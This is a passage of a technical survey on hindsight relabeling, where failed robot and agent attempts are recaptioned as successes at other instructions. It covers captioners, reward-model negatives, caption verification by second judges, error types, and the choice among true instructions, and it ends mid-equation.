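# Hindsight relabeling of failed instruction-following attempts as positive examples

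## Failed attempts, instructions and training labels

Hindsight relabeling turns the failures of an instruction-following agent into useful training data. The agent, typically a robot arm or a character in a simulated world, receives an instruction in words but does something else. Ordinarily, the episode goes into the training data only as a failure. With hindsight relabeling, a person or a program also identifies an instruction that the behavior did satisfy, and the episode goes in again as a success at that instruction.

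In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) told a physical robot arm to put a green container in a bowl. At the start of training, it never succeeded, and it often grabbed some tape instead, regardless of the instruction. One attempt ended with the tape in the bowl. In another, the arm moved the container toward the bowl but did not get it in. Both attempts score zero on the original instruction, but the first is a good demonstration of how to put tape in a bowl.

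### When an attempt satisfies an instruction

An attempt $\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{T-1}, o_T)$ is the recorded sequence of observations and actions from one episode. Many papers call it a "trajectory" or "rollout". Work on failure detection, such as *I-FailSense* (2025), drops the actions because the images are enough to judge an attempt. An instruction $g$ is text, and the commanded instruction is the one the agent had when it made the attempt. The function $S(\tau, g)$ equals 1 if the attempt carried out the instruction and 0 otherwise.

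"Failed" therefore means only that $S(\tau, g) = 0$ for the commanded $g$. The attempt may still satisfy other instructions. In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to describe robot videos, and they count even "doing nothing" among the things a video can show.

The table below shows the two failures from the robot arm, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and adds a success, $\tau_3$, and a looser instruction, $g_3$. The commanded instruction was $g_1$ in all three attempts.

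| Attempt | $g_1$: "put the green container in the bowl" | $g_2$: "put the tape in the bowl" | $g_3$: "put something in the bowl" | $g_4$: "move the green container" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_1$: puts the tape in the bowl | no | yes | yes | no |
| $\tau_2$: pushes the container, but not into the bowl | no | no | no | yes |
| $\tau_3$: puts the container in the bowl | yes | no | yes | yes |

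Only one attempt did what it was told, but half of the twelve cells say yes.

Researchers have made different choices about how much of an attempt a judge sees when filling in such a table. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) checks a single state of the world against the instruction. That is enough for $g_3$ if the bowl started out empty, but not for $g_4$, because a picture of a container on a table does not show whether it has moved. Nair and colleagues compare the first image with a later one, which is enough for $g_4$ but not for instructions about manner, such as closing a drawer slowly. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) allows the check to depend on the whole attempt, as $S(\tau, g)$ does.

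An instruction also covers many outcomes. Jiang and colleagues describe it as specifying a region of possibly scattered states. For example, infinitely many arrangements put a red ball in front of a blue cube. Likewise, one outcome fits many instructions.

Treating $S$ as yes or no is an idealization, and someone has to decide the borderline cases. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) count a block as "above" another only if it is in the adjacent square, so a block in the far corner of the grid doesn't count. They describe this choice as arbitrary. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, a model that judges robot videos, requires the task to be complete at the end of the attempt, so an object that the robot places and then knocks over is a failure. Even with a rule, the video may not be enough to decide whether an attempt succeeded.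 One person labeled 200 community robot videos for Chen's evaluation and found 65 ambiguous.

### Relabeling when the goal is a state

The reward in this kind of training is usually sparse, so the agent is rewarded only for completing the task. An agent that never completes it gets the same reward after every attempt, which gives no indication of which attempts were better.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a toy problem. The agent starts with a string of $n$ bits and must reach a randomly chosen target string by flipping one bit at a time. It receives a reward of $-1$ at every step until the strings match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that starts out flipping bits at random will essentially never hit the target. DQN, a standard learning algorithm, solved the problem only up to 13 bits on its own,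 but up to 50 bits with hindsight experience replay.

The method needs a function $f_g(s)$ that checks whether state $s$ achieves goal $g$, and a function $m(s)$ that returns a goal which $s$ achieves, so that $f_{m(s)}(s) = 1$ always holds. Suppose an episode aimed at $g$ ended in state $s_T$ without reaching $g$. The algorithm stores each step of the episode with the original goal $g$, where every reward is $-1$. In the simplest version, it then stores each step again with the goal $g' = m(s_T)$, which the final state achieves, and recomputes the rewards using $f_{g'}$.

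Relabeling is reasonable because the goal influences which actions the agent picks but not what those actions do to the world, so a step taken in pursuit of one goal is valid evidence about any other. The learning algorithm must be "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for a different purpose.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck, or pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. The goal was a position in space, and $m$ returned the object's final position. Their base algorithm solved none of the three tasks without relabeling, but solved all three almost perfectly with it. Newer methods for agents with goals of this kind, such as *GCHR* (2025), still start from the same relabeling step.

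### Why language is harder

Both functions are available without extra work when the goal is a position, because the simulator tracks where the box is, but both take extra work when the goal is a sentence.

*Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) separates two difficulties with $m$. First, nobody has a formula that turns the state of the world into an instruction it fulfills. The camera records pixels, which do not contain the sentence "put the tape in the bowl". Second, the answer is not unique. An agent that has picked up a banana has satisfied both "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow", just as both $g_2$ and $g_3$ are correct for $\tau_1$. The question of which goal to choose always comes up with sentences, but not when a goal is a complete state of the world, because each outcome then achieves exactly one goal.

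Early work on language got around the first difficulty by building simulated worlds that generate descriptions of what happens in them. For one of their two methods in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, for example, Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022) wrote a program that is given the object the simulated robot touched. If the robot was told to reach the green cube but reached the blue one, the program supplies the instruction "reach the blue cube". Outside such worlds, a captioner, either a person or a learned model, has to provide the description and can get it wrong.

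Language instructions also make the checking function $f$ hard to write. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that to reward an agent for following instructions, a programmer must write an interpreter for the whole instruction language that can test any sentence against any state. This is tedious for a small artificial grammar and was infeasible for ordinary English, so they trained a neural network to do the checking.

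### The reward model and where its negatives come from

Such a network is a reward model: a learned function that scores how well an attempt satisfies an instruction. In the form that matters most here it is a classifier, or discriminator, $D_\phi(\tau, g)$, whose output between 0 and 1 estimates the probability that $S(\tau, g) = 1$. It learns from positive pairs (an attempt and an instruction, labeled "satisfied") and negative pairs (labeled "not satisfied"). Writing $P$ and $N$ for the two collections, training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

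$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,g)\sim P}\big[\log D_\phi(\tau,g)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(\tau,g)\sim N}\big[\log\big(1-D_\phi(\tau,g)\big)\big].$$

If the model gives a pair a score of 0.9 and the label is positive, the pair adds about 0.1 to the loss. If the label is negative, the same score adds about 2.3, and training pushes the score down hard. For a pair that appears with frequency $p$ among the positives and $n$ among the negatives, setting the derivative of $-p\log D - n\log(1-D)$ to zero gives the score that minimizes the loss, $D = p/(p+n)$. This formula doesn't include the truth, $S(\tau,g)$, so the model learns to match the labels whether or not they are correct.

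Bahdanau and colleagues use this loss and give the agent a reward of 1 whenever the score passes 0.5. Nair and colleagues also use it, and Chen uses it with some adjustments. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to train one of three outputs. The other two are an estimate of progress and a comparison between two attempts.

Positive pairs come from demonstrations or from people who describe recordings after the fact. All the positives in Nair and colleagues' data came from such descriptions, so their reward model learned from hindsight instructions from the start. Negative pairs are harder to get because few people set out to collect them. They usually come from three places.

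Bahdanau and colleagues pair each state the agent reaches during training with the instruction it was given, and label every pair negative without checking whether the agent succeeded. These labels are likely to be correct while the agent rarely succeeds, but become less reliable as it improves.

**Swapped instructions.** An attempt can be turned into a negative example by pairing it with a different instruction from the instruction pool, the set from which training pairs come. For example, the video of $\tau_2$ with the instruction $g_2$ makes a negative pair with no extra work. Nair and colleagues build negatives this way, and so do Liang and colleagues, who set the progress target to zero for behavior that belongs to another task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) choose the instructions more carefully. They have language models write instructions that a successful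 video would only partly satisfy, or not satisfy at all, and then have a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text) check the result. They call this "inverse-HER" because it turns successes into failures.

A **recorded failure** is an attempt that a person or a simulator has judged not to satisfy its instruction. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gathered 2,197 labeled attempts from fourteen public sources, a little over half of them failures, to test how well existing models detect failure. The best of the thirteen models tested reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5.

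Some systems also cut the video short or reverse it. Chen acknowledges that this can go wrong, because a shortened attempt may satisfy a shorter instruction. For example, if $\tau_3$ is cut off just before the container reaches the bowl, it fails $g_1$ but still satisfies $g_4$.

The mix of constructed and recorded failures in the training data matters, but the evidence doesn't clearly show how much. When Lee and colleagues removed all the negatives they had made from successful videos, leaving only recorded failures from a single robot platform, their smaller model's average error on a five-point scale rose from 0.845 to 1.450. But much of their benchmark was made by the same procedure as the removed negatives, so some of that gap must come from training on the same kind of failure as the test contains. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a detector can do well on constructed failures by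 recognizing traces of the construction. On the Navasardyan benchmark, where three quarters of the failures happened naturally, the larger RoboReward model scored 0.62.

A model also learns less from easy negatives than from hard ones. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a test in which Robometer scored 3,584 recorded attempts at opening a drawer, first with the real instruction and then with altered ones. An unrelated instruction ("pick up the cup") brought every score close to zero, so the model had learned to distinguish between kinds of task. But naming the wrong drawer raised the scores of attempts that had opened the right one. *CriticHack* concludes that the model does not connect the words to the particular drawer, and that it would need training examples of the same action on a different object. The pair $(\tau_1, g_1)$ is such an example, and a robot produces one each time it grabs the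 wrong object.

### Two uses of a relabeled pair

Once $\tau_1$ is known to satisfy $g_2$, the pair $(\tau_1, g_2)$ can be used to train the policy or the reward model. The policy, which is the network that chooses the agent's actions, learns that the movements in $\tau_1$ are a way to carry out $g_2$. Sumers and colleagues train a policy to imitate its relabeled attempts, while Xu and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The reward model takes the pair as a positive example and learns what $g_2$ looks like when done, which need not depend on how the arm got there.

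A single system can take both positive and negative examples from the same episode. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a program acting as a caregiver watches each episode and describes what the agent achieved. These descriptions become positive pairs for a reward classifier, and every other instruction the agent knows becomes a negative pair. The classifier then helps choose substitute goals for training the policy. The negative labels are correct because the caregiver, by default, gives every valid description from the set it uses, so the agent did not satisfy any instruction in that set that the caregiver leaves out.

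Most captioners are far less thorough, which affects the policy and the classifier differently. Relabeling by itself produces only positive pairs. A policy that learns by imitation can train on these alone, but the classifier also needs negatives, because without them a model that outputs 1 for every input has a perfect loss.

Suppose a captioner returns one instruction per failed attempt, $g_2$ for $\tau_1$ and $g_4$ for $\tau_2$. The original negative labels stay because they are still correct. A dash marks a pair with no label.

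| Attempt | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ | $g_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_1$, before relabeling | negative | – | – | – |
| $\tau_1$, after | negative | positive | – | – |
| $\tau_2$, before relabeling | negative | – | – | – |
| $\tau_2$, after | negative | – | – | positive |
| $\tau_3$, before and after | positive | – | – | – |

Relabeling has raised the number of positive pairs from one to three. Seven of the twelve pairs still have no label, and instruction swapping draws its negatives from these seven. Four of them would be correct negatives. The other three, $(\tau_1, g_3)$, $(\tau_3, g_3)$ and $(\tau_3, g_4)$, are successes, so a "not satisfied" label would make each a false negative.

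## How the new instruction is produced and checked

Early simulated worlds used scripted captioners, which give correct captions. Later captioners learned from the agent's own successes, and many recent ones are general-purpose models trained on internet data. Learned captioners make mistakes, so systems that use them also need a way to catch bad captions.

### Teachers that read the simulator's state

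*ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) calls the captioner a "teacher". A person could do this job, but the paper used a program that looks up the outcome in the simulator.

They tested relabeling in ViZDoom, a 3D world based on the game Doom, where the agent sees only the screen image. In rooms with seven objects, DQN succeeded 8% of the time without the teacher and 80% with it. On double instructions, such as going to both a red torch and a pillar, success rose from about 12% to 97%. These are averages of only two training runs, but the differences are very large. The agent also learned about as well when the teacher stopped after the first 1% of training, which suggests that a human teacher would not have to watch every episode.

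The teacher can also describe outcomes that nobody would ask for. In a grid world with colored targets and patches of lava, Chan and colleagues compared a teacher that described only useful outcomes with one that also supplied captions like "Reach red lava". With six patches of lava, the agent succeeded 63% of the time with the first teacher and 80% with the second. Walking to a patch of lava takes much the same skill as walking to a target. Agents that first trained only on the unwanted outcomes later learned the real task faster.

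The agent also needed negative examples. To make one, the teacher picked an object the agent had not reached and described it with an instruction that did not fit the object the agent had reached. If the agent reached a green torch and there was a green pillar nearby, the teacher could use "Go to the pillar" but not "Go to the green object". This ruled out false negatives, but only because the program had access to the properties of every object. When the agent reached nothing, the teacher gave no positive caption. Chan and colleagues had tried "Reach no object" for these episodes, but it didn't help.

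### Learning to caption from successes

HIGhER, a method by Cideron and colleagues, removes the need for the teacher. When an agent succeeds, the reward confirms that its attempt satisfies the instruction it was given, so that instruction is a correct caption and no extra labeling is needed. HIGhER trains a captioner on these successes.

They worked in MiniGrid, the grid world that the BabyAI platform uses. The agent has to fetch one of the ten objects in a room, and an instruction can mention up to four attributes, as in "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". An episode ends when the agent picks up the right object or a wrong one, or after 40 steps. The method works as follows:

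1. The agent attempts an instruction. It stores every step, along with the commanded instruction, in its replay buffer, which is the collection of past experience it learns from.
2. If the attempt succeeded, the algorithm adds the final state and the instruction to a separate dataset, which has a training part and a validation part. The captioner, a neural network, learns to produce the words of the instruction from the final state.
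3. If the attempt failed, the algorithm checks whether the captioner is ready for use. This validation gate opens once the validation part is large enough and the captioner scores well enough on it. Until then, the episode counts only as a failure.
4. Once the gate is open, the captioner produces a hindsight instruction from the final state, and the buffer receives a second copy of the episode with that instruction and a positive reward.

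The pseudocode overwrites the first copy, but the text and the diagram keep both.

In the main experiment, Cideron and colleagues began relabeling failed attempts with the captioner after 1,000 successes, when it got only about 18% of the validation instructions right. The agent began to improve immediately and ended up nearly as good as an agent with a perfect captioner. Plain DQN succeeded only about 10% of the time after five million steps.

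Over those five million steps, the captioner's accuracy rose to 78%. Better captions led to more successes, and every success gave the captioner another example. As a result, real successes rose from 10% of the steps stored in the replay buffer soon after the gate opened to 60% by the end, while relabeled episodes fell from 40% to 15%. These figures leave out episodes that ran out of time.

The gate did not affect the final success rate in this environment. Cideron and colleagues got the same result when they used the captioner from the start, when its accuracy was about zero, and when they waited for 2,000 successes, when its accuracy was about 50%. They recommend the gate as a precaution for environments where an undertrained captioner might do harm.

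HIGhER can't help an agent that never succeeds, because its captioner learns only from successful attempts. The robot arm that put tape in the bowl, for example, started with no successes and made only 160 training attempts. The captioner also can't produce instructions with "not" or "or", such as "fetch the red ball or the blue key", because it describes one outcome at a time.

Röder and colleagues compared a scripted captioner with a learned one on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of two objects. Their learned captioner, HIPSS, trains on successes as HIGhER does, but reads the whole sequence of states instead of only the last one. In the hardest setting, with nine colors and three shapes, the arm succeeded about 65% of the time with the learned captioner, 40% with no relabeling, and 30% with the scripted captioner, even though the script's captions were correct.

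Surprisingly, correct captions did worse than no captions at all. Röder and colleagues offer two possible explanations but tested neither. The first is that the learned captions were more varied and their errors made the policy more robust. The second is that the arm may sometimes have failed because it moved badly, not because the instruction was misinterpreted, in which case relabeling the attempt with a different instruction would disturb learning.

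The learned captioner's reported accuracy, 70–85%, is also hard to interpret because it counts matching words. Some mismatches may be harmless, since "box", "block" and "square" all name the same shape in these instructions. The result is weak evidence that wrong captions help. The script's captions were correct, so its poor performance must come from how the policy trained on them, or from chance over five runs.

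### Why failures are harder to caption than successes

A captioner trained on successful attempts learns which instruction goes with an attempt when the agent has done what it was told, but in failed attempts the agent hasn't done that.

In $\tau_2$, the arm pushes the green container toward the bowl but doesn't get it in. If the container ends up in the bowl in every training example where the arm moves it, the captioner's most likely output for $\tau_2$ is $g_1$, "put the green container in the bowl", which is the one instruction already known to be false. The captioner always favors some instruction, because its probabilities over possible instructions sum to 1 and none of its training examples has "nothing" as the right answer.

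A simple check would catch this error. The system has already recorded that the attempt failed at $g_1$, so it can reject any caption that repeats the commanded instruction. But a paraphrase, such as "place the green container inside the bowl", would pass this check.

The agent's successes also cover only what it can already do. Cideron and colleagues tested part of this problem by holding out 60 of their 300 possible objects. Their captioner learned to name some of the held-out objects because each word had appeared in other combinations. However, a network trained from scratch can't learn a word that never appears in the agent's successes.

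HIGhER's validation gate doesn't detect either problem, because its validation examples are successes too. In MiniGrid this matters little for most failures. An agent that picks up a red key when told to fetch a blue ball ends in the same state as one that was told to fetch the key and did. The exceptions are episodes that run out of time before the agent picks anything up, and the pseudocode doesn't exclude these from relabeling. Röder and colleagues avoid the issue by relabeling only when the simulator's collision detection reports that the arm has touched the wrong object, so their captioner only labels failures that look like successes at another instruction.

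On longer tasks, failures can look very different from successes. In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) train agents to follow directions through buildings. They argue that a captioner trained on expert routes may struggle to describe what happens after a wrong turn, because the places and movements that follow are rare in the captioner's training data. They instead use a general-purpose vision-language model and show it one expert route with its human-written directions, so that the model's captions have a similar style.

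### General-purpose models as captioners

A pretrained VLM can supply words that the agent has never acted on. Sumers and colleagues used Flamingo, a VLM from 2022, to teach such words to an agent in a simulated house. They first trained the agent to imitate people, leaving out every episode that mentioned any of ten test objects. The agent could then lift things, but it hadn't learned which objects the words "plane" and "racket" referred to.

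The agent made about 10,000 attempts at "Lift an object" in a room with all ten objects. For each attempt, Flamingo received the last image and the question "What is this object?", and a script put "Lift a" in front of the answer. The agent then trained by imitation on these attempts, with the new instructions attached.

Before this training, the agent lifted the correct object 7.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Afterwards it succeeded 64.4% of the time. A third agent, trained on correct captions from the simulator, reached 97.9%, so most of the remaining gap came from errors in Flamingo's captions.

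The same attempts can also be used to train agents to follow different kinds of instructions, depending on the question used to relabel them. Sumers and colleagues ran a second experiment with five objects in five colors. Asking for the object's name produced an agent that followed 83.0% of instructions that identified objects by name, and asking for its color produced one that followed 80.6% of instructions that identified objects by color.

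Sorting objects into food and toys was harder because Flamingo often labeled the simulated food as a toy, which it arguably resembled. The agent trained with those captions succeeded 60.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding twelve labeled example images to the prompt raised this to 82.8%. Flamingo could also learn an arbitrary list of things that a fictional John Doe likes, and the resulting agent followed 64.2% of those instructions correctly.

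Flamingo is an old model, so the accuracy of its captions is weak evidence of how well current models would do. The task was also easy to caption, since a single image shows what the agent has lifted. The agent could lift objects from the start, so the experiments show that it can learn what words mean from captions, but not that it can learn new movements from them.

When the captioner is a language model that can't see images, a program first has to describe the attempt in text. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) uses this approach, with the language model proposing several candidate instructions per attempt. The model can only use what the description includes. If the description includes the arm's movement but not the object it touched, the model has to guess the object or leave it out.

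A general-purpose model will also caption an attempt that achieved nothing. The question "What is this object?" presupposes that the agent is holding one, and a request to describe what the robot accomplished presupposes that it accomplished something. The model is trained to give plausible answers, so it tends to give one. This hardly mattered in Sumers and colleagues' first experiments, because only about 3% of attempts ended with nothing lifted and they discarded those. Discarding them requires the agent to detect when it has grasped something.

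A weak policy on a real robot produces many more attempts in which nothing meaningful happens. Xu and colleagues found that a VLM usually supplies an instruction even when the motion was accidental, so they give it a list of the objects in the scene and let it answer that nothing meaningful happened. They then check the result with a separate query, which may answer "unsure". Removing any of these measures reduced the benefit of relabeling in their simulated tests.

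### Scoring captions and asking a second judge

HIGhER's gate applies to the captioner as a whole. Once it opens, every caption gets through. Other systems judge each caption separately.

Kim and colleagues weight every caption instead of accepting or rejecting it. They compute two scores with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The first compares the caption with the average of all the frames in the video, and the second compares the landmarks named in the caption, such as a sofa or a staircase, with individual frames. They multiply the training loss by the average of the two scores, so a poorly matched caption has less influence on the policy.

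This catches a caption that mentions a staircase the agent never passed, but it misses mistakes about order because neither score changes if the frames are shuffled. A video of a walk from the kitchen to the bedroom gets the same score when played backwards, although the correct directions are different.

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, uses a stricter check for language-model agents that work with websites and software tools. An attempt here is a written record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and the results it received, so a language model can read all of it. Relabeling takes four stages:

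1. A detector assigns the failure to one of six types, such as an incomplete task or a tool error, and decides whether the attempt contains anything useful. It also gives the attempt a severity weight between 0 and 1. Attempts with major errors, such as invented observations or contradictory reasoning, score below 0.3, and the system drops them. The rest keep their weights, so an attempt with more serious flaws counts for less in training.
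2. An extractor lists what the agent actually found or did, using only facts that appear in the record.
3. One language model, the relabeler, writes a new request that fits this list and rates its own confidence. A second model, the verifier, then reads the request and the original record and gives its own rating. Both ratings must pass a threshold, and the relabeler gets up to three tries.
4. A program converts each accepted pair into training data.

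The relabeler is GPT-4o-mini and the verifier is Qwen2.5-72B, which a different company trained on different data. They are different models because a second check only helps if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If each model accepts 20% of bad captions, both accept only 4% of them when their mistakes are independent, but 20% when their mistakes are the same.

Ding had three annotators check samples of the accepted pairs from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. With one judge, 5.9% of the accepted pairs were wrong. Using the same model twice with different sampling settings reduced this to 4.4%, and using two different models reduced it to 2.9%. On ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that use software tools, the error rate fell from 7.7% with one judge to 4.0% with two different models.

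The samples are small, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. On WebArena, these percentages correspond to about 10 wrong pairs out of 169 with one judge and 4 out of 137 with two. Removing other parts of the pipeline also raised the error rate, to 4.3% without severity weighting and 15.0% without any confidence threshold.

Both judges must normally agree, but if none of the relabeler's tries passes both, the system can keep one on the relabeler's rating alone. That rating must be at least 80% of the usual threshold.

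Compared with training on successes alone, adding the relabeled failures raised the success rate of four models by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points on Ding's held-out WebArena tasks and by 7.6 to 11.4 points on ToolBench. The smallest Qwen model in that comparison improved from 17.8% to 26.5% on WebArena. But it reached 20.4% when the failed attempts were paired with random instructions, so some of the gain doesn't depend on the captions being right.

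One of Ding's examples shows how two judges can miss the same error. An agent had to list which of a user's open issues in a software project had gone 30 days without an update. It retrieved eleven open issues, found that eight had recent updates, and answered that there were eight open issues and that none was out of date. The relabeler turned this into a request for all of the user's open issues, with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted the new request with high confidence because the agent had retrieved all eleven. But its answer gives the wrong number of issues and doesn't list them. An agent trained on this pair learns to respond to a request for a list with an incorrect count.

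Ding also estimates how many wrong pairs training can tolerate. Let $p$ be the share of accepted pairs that are correct, $\Delta$ the benefit of a correct pair, and $\varepsilon$ the most harm a wrong pair can do. The expected gain per pair is then at least

$$p\,\Delta - (1-p)\,\varepsilon.$$

With $p = 0.971$, the net benefit stays positive unless a wrong pair does more than 33 times as much harm as a correct pair does good. This estimate assumes that the judges' errors are independent across attempts. If the judges accept the same kind of mistake every time, the policy trains on it repeatedly and the harm can build up.

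For robots, the judge also has to work from video, and even the best model in Navasardyan and colleagues' test was often wrong about whether an attempt had failed. The low error rates from AgentHER therefore may not apply to robot attempts.

### Random errors and systematic errors

The main evidence that a policy can cope with bad captions comes from a noise experiment by Cideron and colleagues. They took the output of a perfect scripted captioner and swapped each attribute for a wrong one with probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$, the agent performed about 80% as well as with perfect captions, and at $p = 0.8$ it still did better than an agent without relabeling.

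If all four attributes have to be right, only $0.5^4$, or about 6%, of the captions are fully correct at the lower noise level, and only $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, at the higher level.

But this noise was easy to learn from. A partly wrong caption was still useful, because 1.7 attributes were enough on average to pick out the right object in a room. The errors were also scattered. Over many episodes in which the agent picked up something blue, half of the captions contained "blue" and the rest were divided among the other colors, so "blue" was still the most common color word for blue objects. This remains true even at $p = 0.8$ if there are more than five colors and every wrong color is equally likely. With enough episodes, the policy can learn what the word means.

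There is also some doubt about what the experiment measured. According to the abstract, a relabeled episode always gets a positive reward, but the pseudocode recomputes the reward for the new instruction with the environment's reward function. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, a wrong caption would have produced a correctly labeled failure rather than a false positive, so it would not be surprising that the agent could cope with wrong captions.

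Real captioners make different mistakes. They confuse objects that look alike or name something in the background, and they repeat these mistakes on similar images. The table below compares two hypothetical captioners for an agent that lifts each of ten objects equally often. The first is wrong half the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine objects. The second calls every plane a racket but is otherwise always right.

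| | Random errors | Planes always called rackets |
|---|---|---|
| Captions that are correct | 50% | 90% |
| "Lift a racket" captions where the agent lifted a racket | 50% | 50% |
| "Lift a racket" captions where the agent lifted a plane | about 6% | 50% |
| "Lift a plane" captions where the agent lifted a plane | 50% | there are no such captions |

The second captioner is much more accurate overall, but an agent that learns from it can't tell which of the two objects "racket" refers to and never learns the word "plane". More attempts don't help, because they repeat the same error.

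Sumers and colleagues relabeled the attempts from their first experiment again, this time including 32 example images with correct names in Flamingo's prompt. The share of captions with the right object name rose from 54.7% to 77.2%, but the trained agent's success rate fell from 64.4% to 52.9%.

The difference was in the kind of errors Flamingo made. Without examples, its wrong captions often used words that appeared in no test instruction, such as "ping pong paddle" for the racket, so they did little harm. With examples, Flamingo had learned which ten names to choose from. When it was uncertain, it named another of the ten objects, often one in the background. The agent then learned to lift the wrong object in response to an instruction used in the test.

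Precision, the share of correct captions among those that name one of the ten objects, is a useful measure of caption quality. Sumers and colleagues compared four sets of captions across these objects and found that precision predicted the agent's success much better than overall accuracy did.

Removing the half of the captions in which Flamingo was least confident raised precision. The agent trained with the example images then improved from 52.9% to 78.6% success, even though it had half as many attempts to learn from. Without the examples, the same filter raised success only from 64.4% to 66.1%, because Flamingo's confidence did not reliably indicate whether its captions were right.

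The agent's tolerance of caption errors in MiniGrid doesn't generally carry over to real captioners. In MiniGrid, the agent performed 80% as well as with perfect captions, although few of its captions were entirely correct. With Flamingo's example-based captions, 77.2% of which were correct, the agent reached only 54% of its success rate with perfect captions.

Another difference between the two experiments is that Cideron and colleagues' agent kept receiving true rewards for the instructions it was given, which could correct what it had learned from a bad caption. The agent in the Flamingo experiment learned only by imitation, so it had no such correction. A reward model trained on the same captions would have a similar problem, since it would learn wrongly captioned attempts as examples of success.

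The comparison also shows a weakness in gates that check only accuracy. The more accurate of Flamingo's two unfiltered caption sets produced the worse agent, and such a gate would have selected that set.

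## Choosing among several instructions that are all true

A caption can be correct and still make a poor training example. In $\tau_1$, the arm puts the tape in the bowl, so "put the tape in the bowl", "put something in the bowl", "move the tape" and "move something" are all true. Checking captions for errors therefore doesn't help to choose among them.

### What the choice changes

Suppose that of 100 attempts, 5 put the tape in the bowl, 10 put something in the bowl, 30 move the tape and 90 move something. Knowing that an attempt satisfied "move something" rules out only 10 of the 100. In information theory, a fact that holds in a share $p$ of cases carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so "move something" carries 0.15 bits and "put the tape in the bowl" carries 4.3. A policy that imitates attempts labeled "move something" mostly learns to repeat what it already does. Generic captions also cause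 false negatives if they enter the instruction pool, because most attempts satisfy them.

More detail isn't always better. "Put the tape in the bowl, leaning against the left side" is more informative, but few people would ask for it. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. An exact state is useless as a goal there because the agent will never see it again. Detail also gives a captioner more chances to be wrong. If each claim in a caption independently has a 95% chance of being right, a caption with five claims has only a 77% chance of being entirely right.

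The choice also affects how much an example helps with the commanded task. "Put the tape in the bowl" shares the bowl and the placing movement with "put the green container in the bowl", while "move the tape" shares much less. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated tests, the robot had to close a microwave, and its failed attempts received captions such as "Pull the microwave door open". Xu and colleagues suggest that such examples help because they involve the same objects and related actions. Ding tells the relabeling model to match the complexity and style of the original request, which should discourage it from giving a failed attempt at a complex task a trivial instruction.

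Relabeling changes the mix of instructions in the training data. The agent gets many examples of whatever it tends to do by accident and few of anything else. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* reports an example in a simpler version of Craftax. The agent's commands come from a buffer that holds only ten generated instructions. The method gives priority to instructions the agent sometimes achieves over those it always fails or has already mastered. The relabeling agent did better than its competitors on most instructions, but not on "wake up", where an agent trained on the game's true rewards succeeded 90.5% of the time. The paper attributes this to the small buffer, since the agent can lose skills it rarely practices.

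The same paper proposes a formal test under which a hindsight instruction is good if an ideal agent, continuing from the current state, should expect more reward under it than under the original instruction. But this favors easy instructions such as "move something", which an ideal agent can almost always carry out. In practice, the paper relies on the language model's suggestions because it has no way to compute the test.

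### Dividing by how easy an instruction is

In *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) treat the choice as inferring which task the agent was most likely trying to do, given its behavior. This kind of inference is called inverse reinforcement learning. They warn against choosing the task with the highest reward, because this would often assign most attempts to the easiest task.

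Let $R_g(\tau)$ be the total reward of an attempt under instruction $g$, and let $p(g)$ be how often each instruction comes up. Let $\rho(\tau)$ be the part of an attempt's probability that comes from the world, meaning the starting state and how the world responds to each action. The derivation assumes an agent that is more likely to produce attempts with higher rewards:

$$p(\tau \mid g) = \frac{\rho(\tau)\, e^{R_g(\tau)}}{Z(g)}, \qquad Z(g) = \sum_{\tau} \rho(\tau)\, e^{R_g(\tau)}.$$

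$Z(g)$, the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is large when many attempts earn a high reward under $g$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each instruction after seeing the attempt. The factor $\rho(\tau)$ drops out because it is the same for every instruction:

$$q(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g)\, \exp\big(R_g(\tau) - \log Z(g)\big).$$

Eysenbach and colleagues also show that this is the best way to relabel a fixed set of attempts, in the sense that it brings the pairs of attempts and instructions as close as possible to the ideal distribution $p(g)\,p(\tau \mid g)$. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one attempt, the part of the divergence that depends on the label is

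$$\sum_g q(g \mid \tau)\big[\log q(g \mid \tau) - \log p(g) - R_g(\tau) + \log Z(g)\big],$$

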